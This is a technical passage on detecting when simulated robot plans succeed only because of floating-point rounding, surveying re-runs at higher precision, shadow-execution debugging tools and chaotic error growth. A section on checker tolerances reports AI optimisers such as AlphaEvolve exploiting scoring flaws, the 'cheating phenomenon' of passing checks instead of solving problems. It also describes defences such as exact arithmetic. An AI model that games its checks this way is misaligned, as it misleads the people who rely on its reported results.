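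Other changes are harder to notice because they happen inside the simulator. An iterative contact solver may stop when an update is smaller than a tolerance. In binary32, an update can become too small to change the stored number, or the solver can alternate between two neighbouring values until it reaches its iteration limit. In binary64, the solver may continue to a better solution. If the outcome then changes, part of the reason is that the solver did more work, so the tester should compare iteration counts as well as outcomes.

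Some programs' tolerances depend on the precision. Suppose a simulator treats two bodies as touching if the gap between them, in metres, is less than 100 times the ulp at 1. This tolerance is about 12 micrometres in binary32 and 0.00002 nanometres in binary64. A ball one micrometre above a table therefore counts as touching it in the nominal run but not in the re-run. To isolate the effect of rounding, the tester has to keep the tolerance at its binary32 value, even though that value may be a poor choice at the higher precision.

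*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) examines this interaction in linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. It proves that a version of the standard simplex method makes the same decisions in floating-point arithmetic as in exact rational arithmetic if the precision and the tolerance suit each other and the problem. The theorem does not cover physics engines, but it is a good reason to repeat a suspicious re-run with a second tolerance.

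Re-running at higher precision also changes the library functions. The binary32 and binary64 versions of a sine function are separate code and may use different approximations. If the outcome changes, the tester can run the binary64 simulator with the binary32 sine to see whether that function is responsible.

### Recorded actions and live policies

A fixed plan has the same actions in every run, so replaying them tests the whole plan. A policy may choose different actions if rounding changes the state even slightly, so the tester can either replay the actions from the nominal run or let the policy choose again.

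Replaying the recorded actions shows whether those movements would have worked in a more accurate simulation, while running the policy again shows whether it would have succeeded there, perhaps with different movements.

| Recorded actions at higher precision | Policy re-run at higher precision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| success | success | no sign that the outcome depends on rounding |
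| failure | success | the movements depended on rounding, but the policy corrects for the difference |
| success | failure | the policy's choices are sensitive to small changes in what it observes |
| failure | failure | the nominal success probably depended on rounding |

Replaying recorded actions can fail even when the policy is excellent. For example, a policy might balance a one-metre pole with a weight at the top. Without corrections, a small error in the pole's angle grows about 23-fold every second. If the forces were recorded in a binary32 run, a discrepancy of 6 × 10⁻⁸ radians can grow to 0.1 radians in under five seconds, and the pole soon falls. The live policy would correct the lean as it developed.

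The policy re-run is usually the more relevant test for a robot that observes its surroundings. The replay is closer to how a machine operates when it carries out stored commands without feedback. Success in the policy re-run does not validate the nominal trajectory, so it would be a mistake to save that trajectory as a demonstration for training other policies.

A policy that will run in binary32 on the robot should stay in binary32 during the test, with its observations rounded to that format. Otherwise a change in outcome could come from either the physics or the policy's own arithmetic. The tester should also replay actions by step number, not by simulated time, because every action has the same time stamp on the stopped clock.

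### Code written for one precision

Higher precision can also make a correct program go wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting and Fixing Precision-Specific Operations for Measuring Floating-Point Errors*, give the example of a function that rounds x to a whole number by computing

(x + n) − n, with n = 6,755,399,441,055,744.

The constant n is 1.5 × 2⁵². For moderate values of x, the sum x + n lies between 2⁵² and 2⁵³, where neighbouring binary64 numbers are exactly 1 apart. The addition therefore rounds x to an integer, and the subtraction removes n. If x is 2.3, the result is 2, as the programmer intended. At 120 bits the sum keeps the fraction and the function returns 2.3, so a tool that used the 120-bit result as its reference would report an error of 13 per cent in a correct answer.

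A simulator might use this trick to find the grid cell that contains an object. At higher precision, the computed cell number would no longer be an integer. The rollout might then fail, and a sound plan would appear to depend on rounding. Directed rounding can cause a similar false positive, since rounding up turns 2.3 into 3 instead of 2.

To find out how common such operations are, Wang and colleagues examined 48 double-precision functions in version 2.19 of the GNU C mathematical library. They ran each function on 1,000 to 5,000 inputs and calculated a higher-precision value alongside every result. They looked for single operations that greatly magnified the relative error in at least 70 per cent of executions, since ordinary cancellation usually magnifies an error for only a few inputs. They filtered out operations that deliberately compute tiny corrections and checked the rest by reading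 the code.

They found 153 precision-specific operations in 25 of the 48 functions. Many functions share code, so only 48 of these operations, in 10 files, were distinct. Forty-four used the rounding trick. Two split a number into two parts for accurate multiplication, using a constant that suits only binary64. The other two edited the bits of a stored number directly, which has no obvious equivalent in a longer format.

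The remedy is to drop back to the original precision just before such an operation and return to the higher precision just after it. For 21 of the functions, the researchers could compare the results with a separate calculator that guarantees its accuracy. Some of the average relative errors were:

| Function | Original binary64 | Higher precision throughout | Higher precision with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
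| Sine | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.04 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Tangent | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Exponential | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |

An average error of 4 per cent in the sine function would ruin most robot simulations. *Empirical Research and Automatic Processing Method of Precision-specific Operation* (Wang and He, 2015) shows the damage to a single value, exp(−0.0277), which is 0.97268013 to eight places. Ordinary double precision was correct to about 15 digits, but raising the precision of every instruction inside the function gave 0.97268157, which is correct to only five decimal places.

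With the researchers' manual corrections, the remedy was on average at least as accurate as either alternative for all 21 functions. An automatic version did nearly as well, but it depended on finding every affected operation. At its stricter settings it missed one such operation in the power function, and the function's average error was then about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

These false alarms had already appeared in published research. Wang and colleagues showed that precision-specific operations had caused three large errors reported in an earlier study of numerical software. One relative error, reported as 285 per cent, was really about 5 × 10⁻¹². They suspected the same fault in an earthquake program that Bao and Zhang had listed as inaccurate, but could not confirm it without the inputs.

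A full re-run can avoid most of this trouble by using library functions designed for the new precision, instead of running the binary64 code at higher precision. The GNU library has separate versions of most functions for its three main formats, and MPFR has its own. The tester still has to find any such tricks in the simulator's own code and keep them at their original precision.

### Solutions that exploit a checker's tolerance

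The best-documented cases of optimisers exploiting numerical checks come from mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those whose results score well. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems and sometimes observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

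One problem asked for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. In *math discovery at scale*, a post about the same experiments, Tao (2025) explains that the first checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve then put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the checker counted their distances as equal. Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic to prevent such exploits.

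Re-running that checker with more digits might not have helped. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁹ and two corners are 10⁻¹² apart, their distances from any third corner differ by at most 10⁻¹², so the check passes at any precision. In the published version of the experiment, the score was instead based on the error in the distances divided by the square of the shortest side. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which each corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none in which each has four. A robot task that counts an object as stationary below some small speed has the same weakness, because a plan can exploit the threshold even without rounding error.

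*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) points out that a numerical check on a formula for cause and effect can accept a wrong formula if its error is below the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance helps only up to a point, because floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish arbitrarily small differences. For one class of problems, the paper uses exact arithmetic on randomly chosen integers, which allows an upper bound to be calculated for the chance of accepting a wrong formula.

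When searching for cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues also required the contacts to lie within a cube of side 100, so that AlphaEvolve could not exploit numerical errors with nearly parallel cylinders. In a problem about points lying on lines, they allowed only whole-number coordinates for the points and rational slopes and intercepts for the lines. This let the computer check each point exactly but ruled out some valid arrangements.

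A result checked with a tolerance can still be genuine. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system that packed 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Its checker allowed errors of up to 10⁻⁶. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports a sum of 2.635983 for this system and 2.635863 for AlphaEvolve, whose checker allowed no overlap.

The tolerance cannot explain the improvement. Suppose a packing passes with tolerance t. Reducing every radius by t/2 removes the overlaps between circles, and scaling the packing down by a factor of 1 + t brings every circle inside the square. The resulting packing is valid, so the tolerance can have added at most about 15.6t to the sum of the radii, or 0.000016. The improvement was 0.00012, more than seven times as much. Reducing each radius by 10⁻⁸ was enough to make the ShinkaEvolve packing valid, and this lowered the sum by only 0.00000026.

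Other invalid packings have nothing to do with precision. In *SpecEvo* (2026), language models wrote programs to pack 21 circles into a rectangle, and overlapping circles were by far the most common fault. Most of the overlaps were large because the programs had enlarged the circles without rechecking the distances, and a looser tolerance would have accepted almost none of them.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a stricter check. The checker shares no code with the programs that produce the packings, allows no overlap and recomputes the sum of the radii. It also shrinks the circles slightly, because a floating-point comparison with zero tolerance still has rounding errors and could accept circles that overlap by about 10⁻¹⁶.

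AI agents on the platform EinsteinArena ran into the limits of double precision while working on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that the agents raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604. The checker added up the overlaps and accepted an arrangement only if the total was zero. It could treat a very small overlap as zero, because binary64 cannot represent changes much smaller than 10⁻¹⁶ near 2, the distance between the centres of two touching unit spheres.

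Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that the platform's developers moved the checker to 80 decimal digits overnight, while agents were still competing. For an arrangement of 594 spheres, an agent reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰, but not to zero. The agent then noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were very close to integers, and it adjusted the arrangement to make them exact, which gave a provably valid solution. The extra digits had shown that the arrangement was very nearly valid, but proving that the overlap was zero required exact numbers. Bianchi and colleagues say that the agents optimised aggressively against the scoring function, but do not report that any agent deliberately exploited rounding.

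Two other projects re-checked their results more formally. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives a new bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices must grow. AlphaEvolve improved the search program, which worked in floating-point arithmetic. The researchers then rounded the program's solution to fractions and redid the calculation in exact arithmetic, replacing each logarithm with a conservative fractional estimate. Neither this check nor the final one on EinsteinArena overturned any solution for having won through rounding.

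The check in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) is closer to re-running a rollout, because it follows a process over many steps. AdaBoost is a learning algorithm that repeatedly changes the weights of its training examples, and the paper gives a counterexample to the idea that it always settles into a cycle. The check encloses the state in intervals for the first 140 updates, rounding the bounds outward each time. A second program, written with different mathematical software, reproduces the key inequalities. According to the paper, a mistake in the specification would affect both programs.

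The outward rounding keeps the number of bits manageable. In exact arithmetic, squaring a number can double its length, so a 24-bit number squared at every step of a simulation could grow to about 26 billion bits after 30 steps. Rounded intervals tend to widen, however, and over 100,000 steps of a robot simulation they would probably become too wide to establish whether two bodies had touched.

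## Tracking rounding error alongside a single run

A re-run at higher precision shows whether a more accurate calculation reaches the same outcome, but not where in the program the two runs diverged. Shadow execution is a way to look for that point during a single run. The program computes in its ordinary arithmetic while a debugging tool keeps either a more accurate value or an error estimate for each number. Developers built these tools for numerical software, so what they can do for plans is again partly an inference.

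### A more accurate copy of every number

When the program computes z = x + y, the tool looks up its accurate copies of x and y, adds them with many more bits, and stores the result as its copy of z. The residue of z is this accurate copy minus the program's value. When the program compares two numbers, the tool can also compare their accurate copies and report if the two comparisons give different results.

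Benz, Hildebrandt and Hack's *FpDebug* (2012) works on the compiled program and uses the MPFR library for its higher-precision copies. Herbgrind, presented in *Finding Root Causes of Floating Point Error* (Sanchez-Stern, Panchekha and colleagues, 2017), does the same, with 1,000 bits of precision by default. It measures the error at the program's outputs, branches, and conversions from floating-point numbers to integers. A plan's success test is a branch, so Herbgrind would measure the error there.

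Long programs contain many inaccurate numbers that affect nothing, so Herbgrind reports an operation only if its error reaches one of these places. It also calculates the error each operation would make if its inputs were exact, so that it doesn't flag operations that merely receive inaccurate numbers. In one test, a program for plotting complex functions drew speckles where the picture should have been smooth. Herbgrind traced them to the subtraction √(x² + y²) − x inside the formula for a complex square root, and rewriting that expression removed the speckles.

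FPSanitizer also uses MPFR, but a compiler inserts the extra operations when it builds the program. Such tools are slow mainly because they emulate the extra bits in software, according to *Fast Methods to Detect and Debug Numerical Errors with Shadow Execution* (Chowdhary, 2022).

### Recovering the error of one addition

There is a way to avoid the extra bits. If an addition rounds to nearest and nothing overflows, its rounding error is itself a floating-point number, and a few ordinary operations recover it exactly. Such a sequence is called an error-free transformation. Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2022), in *Fast Shadow Execution for Debugging Numerical Errors using Error Free Transformations*, use Donald Knuth's version for addition:

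- s = a + b
- b′ = s − a
- a′ = s − b′
- δ = (a − a′) + (b − b′)

Every operation here rounds in the usual way. The numbers a′ and b′ are the parts of a and b included in the sum s, and δ is the rounding error, so a + b equals s + δ exactly.

For the stopped binary32 clock, a is 32,768 and b is 0.001. The sum s rounds to 32,768, so b′ is 0, a′ is 32,768 and δ is 0.001, which is the entire lost step. At 20,000 seconds, where the clock runs too fast, s is 20,000.001953 and δ is about −0.00095.

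The tool then has to carry errors into later operations. If a and b have residues e_a and e_b, the residue of their sum is δ + e_a + e_b. The stopped clock's residue therefore grows by 0.001 s at every step. After 82,000 steps the clock still reads 32,768 s, but its residue has reached 82 s. The deadline test, which compares the clock with 32,850 s, now gives different results for the clock and for the clock plus its residue. A tool that checks branches would report the test at that step.

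For a product, processors with a fused multiply-add can recover δ in one operation, and the residue is

δ + b·e_a + a·e_b + e_a·e_b.

Chowdhary and Nagarakatte's tool, EFTSanitizer, leaves out the last term because the product of two small errors is usually negligible.

A residue can hold information that a high-precision copy of a value would lose. In binary64, (1 + 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸) − 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸ gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. A copy of the first sum needs at least 1,024 bits to keep the 1, which is more than Herbgrind's default, but a single binary64 residue can hold it.

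The Shaman library also uses error-free transformations. Its users have to instrument specific parts of the program themselves, according to *Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging* (He and Panchekha, 2026).

| Tool | Source of the residue | How it enters the program |
|---|---|---|
| FpDebug | MPFR copies | works on the compiled program |
| Herbgrind | MPFR copies | works on the compiled program |
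| FPSanitizer | MPFR copies | compiler |
| EFTSanitizer | error-free transformations | compiler |
| Shaman | error-free transformations | programmer |

FPSanitizer and EFTSanitizer can start partway through a run, treating the program's current values as exact. This would be useful for a long rollout in which only the last collision is in doubt. But the tool would then have no record of earlier errors. If it started an hour after the clock stopped, it would treat the clock's reading as correct.

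### When a large residue absorbs a small one

RePo, He and Panchekha's tool, builds on EFTSanitizer's method. Their main example calculates √(x + 1) − √x and squares the result. With x = 10⁹⁹, the program returns 0, while the true answer is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

| Step | Program's value | True residue | RePo, run 1 | RePo, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = x + 1 | 10⁹⁹ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = √x | 3.2 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.3 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³² | 0 |
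| c = √a | 3.2 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.3 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| y = c − b | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| z = y × y | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Higher-precision re-runs would expose this error only after a large increase in precision. The sum x + 1 needs 329 bits, so re-runs at 113 and 200 bits would also return 0.

RePo's first run gets the first three residues right and misses the other two. The residue of c has two sources. Rounding the square root contributes 1.3 × 10³². The 1 that the program lost in the first step contributes only 1/(2c), or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁰, because the square root shrinks its effect. The first contribution is about 82 powers of ten larger than the second, and a binary64 residue keeps only 16 digits, so the second is lost. The same absorption stopped the clock, but here it occurs in the residue that RePo stores.

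The loss does no harm until the program subtracts b from c. The two large contributions then cancel, and the correct residue of y is only the small one, which the tool has lost. It gives y and z residues of 0 and issues no warning. Any tool that stores its residues as ordinary floating-point numbers has this problem, because one run cannot give it accurate residues for both c and y.

RePo avoids the problem by rerunning the program. With each residue, it stores which operation contributed most to it. When two residues cancel suspiciously well, it looks up their largest contributors, which here are the two square roots. In the second run, it treats the square roots' rounding errors as zero. This makes the residues of b and c badly wrong, but c retains the small contribution and gives the right residue for y, which RePo records. In a third run, it restores the square roots' errors and substitutes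 the recorded value at y. All five residues then match the true ones.

The last line also shows why the product formula needs its final term. The program's value of y is 0, so every term with y as a factor is 0, and only e_y × e_y remains. EFTSanitizer's shorter formula would lose the error at this step even with the right residue for y.

Silencing changes only the tool's records, not the program's own numbers, so a deterministic program takes the same branches in all three runs. RePo relies on that determinism because it identifies each operation by its position in the run. A GPU simulator that adds numbers in a different order each time, like the one in the tennis racket example, would not meet this condition.

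### How often the warnings are wrong

He and Panchekha first tested RePo on 44 scientific programs from three standard collections. They compared it with a reimplementation of EFTSanitizer that corrected two sign errors they had found in the original code. Each tool had to warn wherever the residue reached 2⁴⁵ ulps, which leaves roughly eight reliable bits out of 53. They checked the warnings against MPFR calculations with up to 4,096 bits.

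This repaired EFTSanitizer gave false warnings or missed real ones on 14 of the 44 programs. RePo did so on 4, and made about 38 times fewer such mistakes overall. On one program it made a single mistake where EFTSanitizer made more than 100,000. The gain came from better formulas, not re-execution. One change was to recognise the precision-specific trick of rounding with a large constant.

The second test used 169 smaller programs, most of them difficult calculations from textbooks and papers on numerical analysis. RePo's first run gave false reports on 34 of them. RePo re-executed 29 of those 34 and reduced the number of false reports in 25. On 100 inputs to the square-root example, the first run missed 41 errors and the final run missed none. In six programs, RePo missed fewer errors after re-execution but gave some new false warnings. In one of these, it eliminated all 65 misses and added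 19 false warnings.

RePo needed 3.6 re-executions on average across the 169 programs, but 106 programs needed none and ten reached the limit of 20. He and Panchekha also compared RePo with a tool that calculates residues from values about four times as long as binary64. The two tools differed on 57 programs. RePo was more accurate on 43 of these and less accurate on 8, with mixed results on the rest.

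These figures all count flagged operations, not plan outcomes. A tool might correctly flag thousands of operations in a simulator that have no effect on whether a plan succeeds. Even a tool with one false report in a million could still miss the comparison that determines whether the plan succeeds.

### The shadow takes the program's branches

When a comparison gives different results for the program's numbers and the accurate copies, the tool records the disagreement and follows the program's branch. Herbgrind does this, and so does the parallel version of FPSanitizer that Chowdhary and Nagarakatte (2021) describe in *Parallel Shadow Execution to Accelerate the Debugging of Numerical Errors*. In that version, other processor cores compute the accurate copies, and the original program sends those cores the result of every branch.

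The tool has to do this because a residue compares two values of the same variable at the same point in the calculation. CADNA keeps its three copies together for the same reason.

Suppose a robot sets a block down near the edge of a shelf. At step 4,120 the program calculates a gap of 2 × 10⁻⁸ m between the block's corner and the shelf, and the residue is −5 × 10⁻⁸ m. In exact arithmetic the gap would be −3 × 10⁻⁸ m, so the corner would already have touched. The program registers no contact, and the tool reports the line and the step. If the tool has reported nothing earlier, this is the first decision that rounding reversed.

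The tool can't show what would have happened on the other branch. The block might touch the shelf one step later and settle in the same place, or it might tip over the edge. The later residues may be tiny in either case, because the accurate copies are also computed for a block that made no contact at step 4,120.

A full re-run at higher precision would register the contact and show the block's different final position, but the tester would have to compare detailed records of both runs to trace the difference to step 4,120. It makes sense to use both methods. The tester can use the shadow run to find the step, then restore the state just before it and continue once along each branch.

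The result is more useful when the shadow run shows no reversed comparison and no changed integer before the success test. The accurate copies have then followed the same path as exact arithmetic, so applying the success test to them gives the exact outcome, as long as the copies are accurate enough. For example, the block that lands 1.99997 cm from its target in binary32 lands 2.000012 cm away in binary64. If no earlier branch differed, a shadow run would show a difference of about 0.00004 cm between the nominal value and its accurate copy at the success test, which is more than the 0.00003 cm by which the nominal run passed.

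Some comparisons come out right but could have gone the other way with a different compiler or processor. A tester could look for these by listing every comparison in which the difference between the two values is about as small as their tracked rounding error.

### A one-bit monitor

Bao and Zhang wanted a check with low enough overhead to leave switched on, so their monitor stores a single bit with each number instead of a residue.

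1. If a subtraction cancels more than a set number of leading bits, the monitor marks the result as suspect.
2. Multiplying or dividing a suspect number gives another suspect number.
3. Adding a suspect number to a much larger sound one removes the mark, because the error is now small relative to the total.
4. If a suspect number reaches a comparison or a conversion to an integer, Bao and Zhang's monitor reports the run as unstable and can restart it at higher precision.

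The monitor treats a comparison as a subtraction, so comparing two nearly equal numbers also triggers a report. In an earthquake program, it detected a subtraction of two numbers near 22.109 that cancelled 50 bits and left a relative error of 1.3 per cent. The program then used the result to test whether a volume was positive. In another run of the same code, the program added a number marked as suspect to 2.76, and the monitor correctly removed the mark.

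They tested the monitor on five programs that rounding can make unstable. For each one they sampled 100,000 billion inputs from a narrow range and used 128-bit arithmetic to find the truly unstable ones. These are the results with the limit set at 48 cancelled bits:

| Program | Unstable inputs | Inputs reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| equake (earthquakes) | 3 | 279 | 93 |
| facerec (image matching) | 849 | 12,613 | 15 |
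| galgel | 57,695 | 3,278,089 | 57 |
| deisotope (biochemical data) | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| poly (the hit-or-miss program) | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |

The monitor detected every unstable input at this setting, and even for galgel it reported only about 3 inputs in 100 million. Raising the limit to 52 bits reduced the false alarms, but the monitor then missed both unstable inputs of the hit-or-miss program.

These results depended on manual annotations. Without them, the monitor flagged every run of the first four programs. Many of the false alarms came from loops that pick the largest of several numbers. If two candidates are almost equal, rounding may change which one the loop picks, but the maximum is practically the same. Bao and Zhang marked such places as harmless, along with most tests of whether an iterative method has converged.

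Marking these loops as harmless would take more care in a physics simulator, because it could suppress a warning that the tester needs. A routine that finds the smallest gap between two bodies resembles these loops, but it may also record which edge or corner is closest. The size of the gap barely depends on that choice, but for the tennis racket the choice changed the bounce.

The monitor also relies on dangerous errors coming from cancellation. Bao and Zhang concede that small errors could in theory build up without it, though they found no such case in their programs. The stopped clock is such a case, because nothing cancels when the program adds 0.001 to 32,768. Comparing 32,768 with the deadline of 32,850 cancels only 9 of the 24 bits, and a limit low enough to catch that would produce warnings throughout the simulator.

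### Perturbing only the sensitive operations

*Computing Floating-Point Errors by Injecting Perturbations* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error by running the program twice. Its tool, PI-detector, calculates a condition number for each operation, the factor by which the operation magnifies a small relative error in an input. For x − y, the condition number with respect to x is |x/(x − y)|. If the condition number for an input exceeds 100,000, the second run subtracts one ulp from that input. The difference between the two final results is the estimated error.

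In one example, PI-detector checks the calculation of cos(x) − 0.2 + 10 for an x whose cosine is almost exactly 0.2. The subtraction has a condition number of 2.4 × 10¹⁵, and PI-detector's perturbation changes its result from −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adding 10 rounds away the difference, so the original and perturbed runs both return 10 and PI-detector gives no warning. A tool that looked only for large condition numbers would have given a false warning.

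Tan and colleagues tested PI-detector on 174 inputs known to cause relative errors above 0.1 per cent in small mathematical functions. It missed one, estimating an error of 0.075 per cent when the true error was 0.117 per cent. FPCC, an earlier tool that estimates a condition number for the whole program, missed 34. On 868 inputs with smaller errors, PI-detector gave 13 false alarms to FPCC's 4, although the true errors in those 13 cases averaged about half the threshold.

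PI-detector was also tested on 1,000 systems of 3,000 linear equations, some deliberately made very sensitive to rounding. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.82 and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the errors found by 128-bit arithmetic, and took about a forty-fifth of the time to compute. It is therefore better at ranking calculations by error than at giving the exact size of each error.

Since the perturbed program runs separately, it can take its own branches and reach a different outcome, which a shadow cannot do. But Tan and colleagues tested numerical errors, not branches, and PI-detector's rules do not perturb comparisons. In the hit-or-miss program, no arithmetic operation has a condition number near 100,000, so PI-detector would leave every number unchanged and both single-precision runs would give the same wrong answer. It would also miss the stopped clock, because adding 0.001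 to 32,768 has a condition number of about 1.

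## Trajectories that amplify small errors

A shadow run can measure the rounding error at any step, but the error's later effect depends on the motion. A tiny nudge makes no difference to where a marble rolling to rest in a bowl stops, but it determines which way a pencil standing on its tip falls. When a rollout amplifies small errors as the pencil does, a re-run at higher precision will follow a different path even if the plan did not exploit rounding error.

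### How long a run stays accurate

Suppose two rollouts start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. In a chaotic system, the gap between them grows on average by the same factor every second, so after t seconds it is

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt).

The rate λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The gap grows about 2.7-fold each second if λ is 1 per second, and shrinks if λ is negative. The formula applies only while the gap is small compared with the scene.

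Setting δ(t) equal to the largest error the tester can tolerate and solving for t gives

t = ln(tolerance/δ₀)/λ.

For positions of about a metre, a natural choice for δ₀ is one unit roundoff (the largest relative error of a single rounding) in metres, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ m in binary32 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ m in binary64. The table below gives the times for a tolerance of 1 cm. The last column uses the growth rate of a one-metre pole that nothing is balancing.

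| Significant bits | Time at λ = 1 per second | Time at λ = 3.1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (binary32) | 12 s | 4 s |
| 53 (binary64) | 32 s | 10 s |
| 113 | 74 s | 24 s |
| 200 | 134 s | 43 s |
| 400 | 273 s | 87 s |

Each extra bit of precision halves the starting error, which delays divergence by only (ln 2)/λ, or 0.7 s when λ is 1 s⁻¹. The delay therefore grows only linearly with the number of bits, and a ten-minute rollout at that rate would need about 870 bits.

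These times are slightly too long because the program also rounds at every later step. With λ = 1 and 1,000 steps per second, each adding an error of one unit roundoff, the limit comes about 3 s sooner if the errors have random signs and 7 s sooner if they all have the same sign. The effect is this small because later errors have less time to grow.

Contact between bodies also amplifies errors. Suppose a ball of radius 3 cm bounces between fixed posts of the same radius and travels a metre between bounces. At a head-on impact the two centres are 6 cm apart, so moving the ball sideways by d metres tilts the line between them by d/0.06 radians. The rebound direction changes by twice that angle, so a metre later the ball is about 34d metres from where it would have been. If each bounce multiplies the error by roughly this factor, a rounding error reaches 1 cm after about four bounces in binary32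 and nine in binary64.

That calculation assumes the ball hits the same posts in both runs. If a small difference decides whether it hits or misses a post, the paths separate at once, as they did when the tennis racket landed on a different edge. Friction has a similar threshold, since a block on a slope stays still until the force along the slope exceeds a limit, and a tiny difference in force can decide whether it slides. A steady rate λ doesn't describe these jumps, and a rollout can stay accurate for a minute and then become inaccurate in one step.

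### Comparing outcomes instead of paths

A binary64 re-run of the bouncing ball will diverge from the binary32 path within a few bounces, whether or not the plan exploited rounding. The tester can still run the plan many times at each precision, from starting states that differ by less than anyone could control in reality, and compare how often the ball ends up in the right place.

If the plan succeeds in 90 per cent of binary32 runs but 50 per cent of binary64 runs, about 20 runs at each precision give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Distinguishing 60 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 390 runs at each precision. A single re-run is much weaker evidence, because its outcome may be close to random.

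Comparing paths is still useful early in a rollout, before chaos has greatly amplified small errors. Chaos would produce a gap that starts at the size of a rounding error and grows exponentially. The gap between the stopped clock and the binary64 clock instead grows linearly, by 0.001 s at every step, which points to a faulty calculation.

### How feedback shrinks errors

A live policy can correct errors that a replay lets grow, as with the balanced pole. In a simplified model, the error e changes from one step to the next as

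e_(k+1) = a·e_k + r_k,

where a is the growth factor and r_k is the new rounding error. If a is above 1, the error grows exponentially. A policy that pushes back in proportion to the error replaces a with a − c, where c is the strength of the correction. If a − c is 0.9, the total error can never exceed ten times the largest single rounding error plus whatever remains of the starting error. In binary32 that limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ m, however long the rollout lasts.

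Trained policies do not always amplify small errors. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for policies on seven standard simulated control tasks. They trained policies with three learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) and followed small disturbances of 10⁻⁴ over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. With no controller, the largest exponent was zero on every task. Policies trained with SAC and TD3 made it negative on the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the tasks with a walking or running robot, all three algorithms produced policies with positive exponents.

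For Dreamer V3 they also give the values. If these are growth rates per step, which fits the way they made the measurements, an error of one unit roundoff reaches 0.01 after the following number of steps:

| Task | Exponent | Steps in binary32 | Steps in binary64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 71 | 190 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 75 | 199 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 89 | 239 |
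| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 357 | 953 |
| Pole on a cart, balancing | 0.025 | 483 | 1,290 |

Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so even in binary64 the walkers' paths would be unreliable for most of an episode. These step counts are extrapolated from an experiment whose disturbances were much larger than rounding errors.

A diverging path need not change the outcome. When Dreamer V3 controlled a pole on a cart, the state never settled and small disturbances grew, but the motion stayed within a region that earned high rewards, and the rewards of disturbed and undisturbed runs converged. For the walkers, the rewards diverged as well. Young and Pugeault found that one small change to the starting state could greatly reduce the total reward of a policy that did well on average.

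They then trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty for diverging predictions. The exponent for the standing walker fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while its average reward fell only from 973 to 962. By the formula above, its binary32 path would stay accurate for about 184 steps instead of 71. Switching the whole simulator to binary64 without the penalty would give roughly the same gain.

### Shadowing

In a chaotic system, the computed path soon moves far from the exact path with the same starting point, but it may stay close to the exact path from a slightly different starting point. Mathematicians call this nearby path a shadow.

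A simple example is the rule that triples a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Errors triple as well, so a binary64 calculation has no correct digits left after about 34 steps. Let ε_k be the rounding error at step k, so that the computed numbers follow x_(k+1) = 3x_k + ε_k, without the whole part. Now start an exact path at

y₀ = x₀ + ε₀/3 + ε₁/9 + ε₂/27 + …

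Tripling y₀ turns the term ε₀/3 into ε₀, which is the error the computer makes at that step. The result is y₁ = x₁ + ε₁/3 + ε₂/9 + …, which has the same form as y₀. This repeats at every later step, so if no rounding error is larger than ε, the exact path stays within ε/2 of the computed one.

According to *Shadowing unstable orbits of the Sitnikov elliptic 3-body problem* (2010), Anosov (1967) and Bowen (1972) proved the first general theorems. These cover hyperbolic systems, in which, roughly, every small error steadily grows or steadily shrinks depending on its direction. *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) re-examines a theorem about a particular calculation, which repeatedly applies the rule x_(n+1) = 3.8·x_n(1 − x_n) starting from 0.4. According to the theorem, an exact path stays within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one for ten million steps.

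In other systems, a computed path may have no long shadow (an exact path that stays close to it for a long time). *Efficient method for detection of periodic orbits in chaotic maps and flows* (2007) describes unstable dimension variability, in which the number of directions that magnify errors keeps changing along the path. A robot that keeps making and breaking contact may well behave like this. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) says that a computed path most likely does have a shadow, but that we usually won't know whether it does.

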